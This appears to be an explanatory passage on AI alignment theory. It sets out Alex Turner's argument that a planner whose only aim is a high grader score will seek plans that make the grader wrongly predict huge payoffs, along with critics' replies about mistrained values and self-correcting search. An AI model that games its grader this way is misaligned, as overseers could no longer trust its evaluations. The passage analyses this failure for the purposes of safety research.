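The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that these remedies try to fix a design that people should avoid. In this design, an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only aim is a high evaluation. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. The actor then aims for a high prediction, so if some plan would make the grader wrongly predict an enormous number, the actor has an incentive to find it.

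An agent that wants diamonds also has to estimate how many diamonds a plan will yield, and its estimates may be wrong too, but it gains nothing from a mistaken estimate. Similarly, someone choosing how to spend an evening would turn down a plan that only tricked her into expecting to have fun, unless all she wanted was to rate her plan highly.

The actor's utility function is the grader's output, which it can evaluate exactly for any plan, so what the designers call an error is not an error by the actor's standards. The diamond seeker's true utility is the number of diamonds, and its estimate is only evidence about that number. Both agents compare imagined futures. Turner says he wants to avoid certain ways of designing planners, not planning itself. He also rejects the inference that imperfect values must lead to disaster. In his view, values are influences on decisions that activate in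 particular situations, and an agent with a weak or missing influence merely stops adjusting its plans in that respect.

One reply is that designers who can't build a perfect grader may also fail to give the agent the values they intended. Suppose training produces an agent that cares about diamonds and also about "liemonds", which look like diamonds to its trainers. It will never try to deceive itself, but it will fill the world with liemonds. Showing that Turner's alternative is safer would require comparing the chance that a planner fools its grader with the chance that training instills the wrong values. His critics complain that he examined mainly the first. A grader also has the advantage that designers don't have to decide in advance everything they care about.

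A more constructive reply is that the agent can evaluate its own search method. An agent that knows its estimates contain errors should predict that if it compared a vast number of plans, the highest score would probably be the result of an error. It should therefore give this method a low value, and search less widely or improve its estimates first. In the example with faulty scores, an agent that knew the true values had a standard deviation of 1 would treat a score of 100 as a sign of a fault and discard it.

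This greatly weakens Turner's objection for planners whose estimates are about the world. It doesn't help the actor whose only aim is a high evaluation, since that actor has no reason to discard the 100. It also doesn't help an agent that cannot recognize its own errors. The agent that values liemonds would see nothing wrong with a plan to make more of them, however carefully it examined its search.
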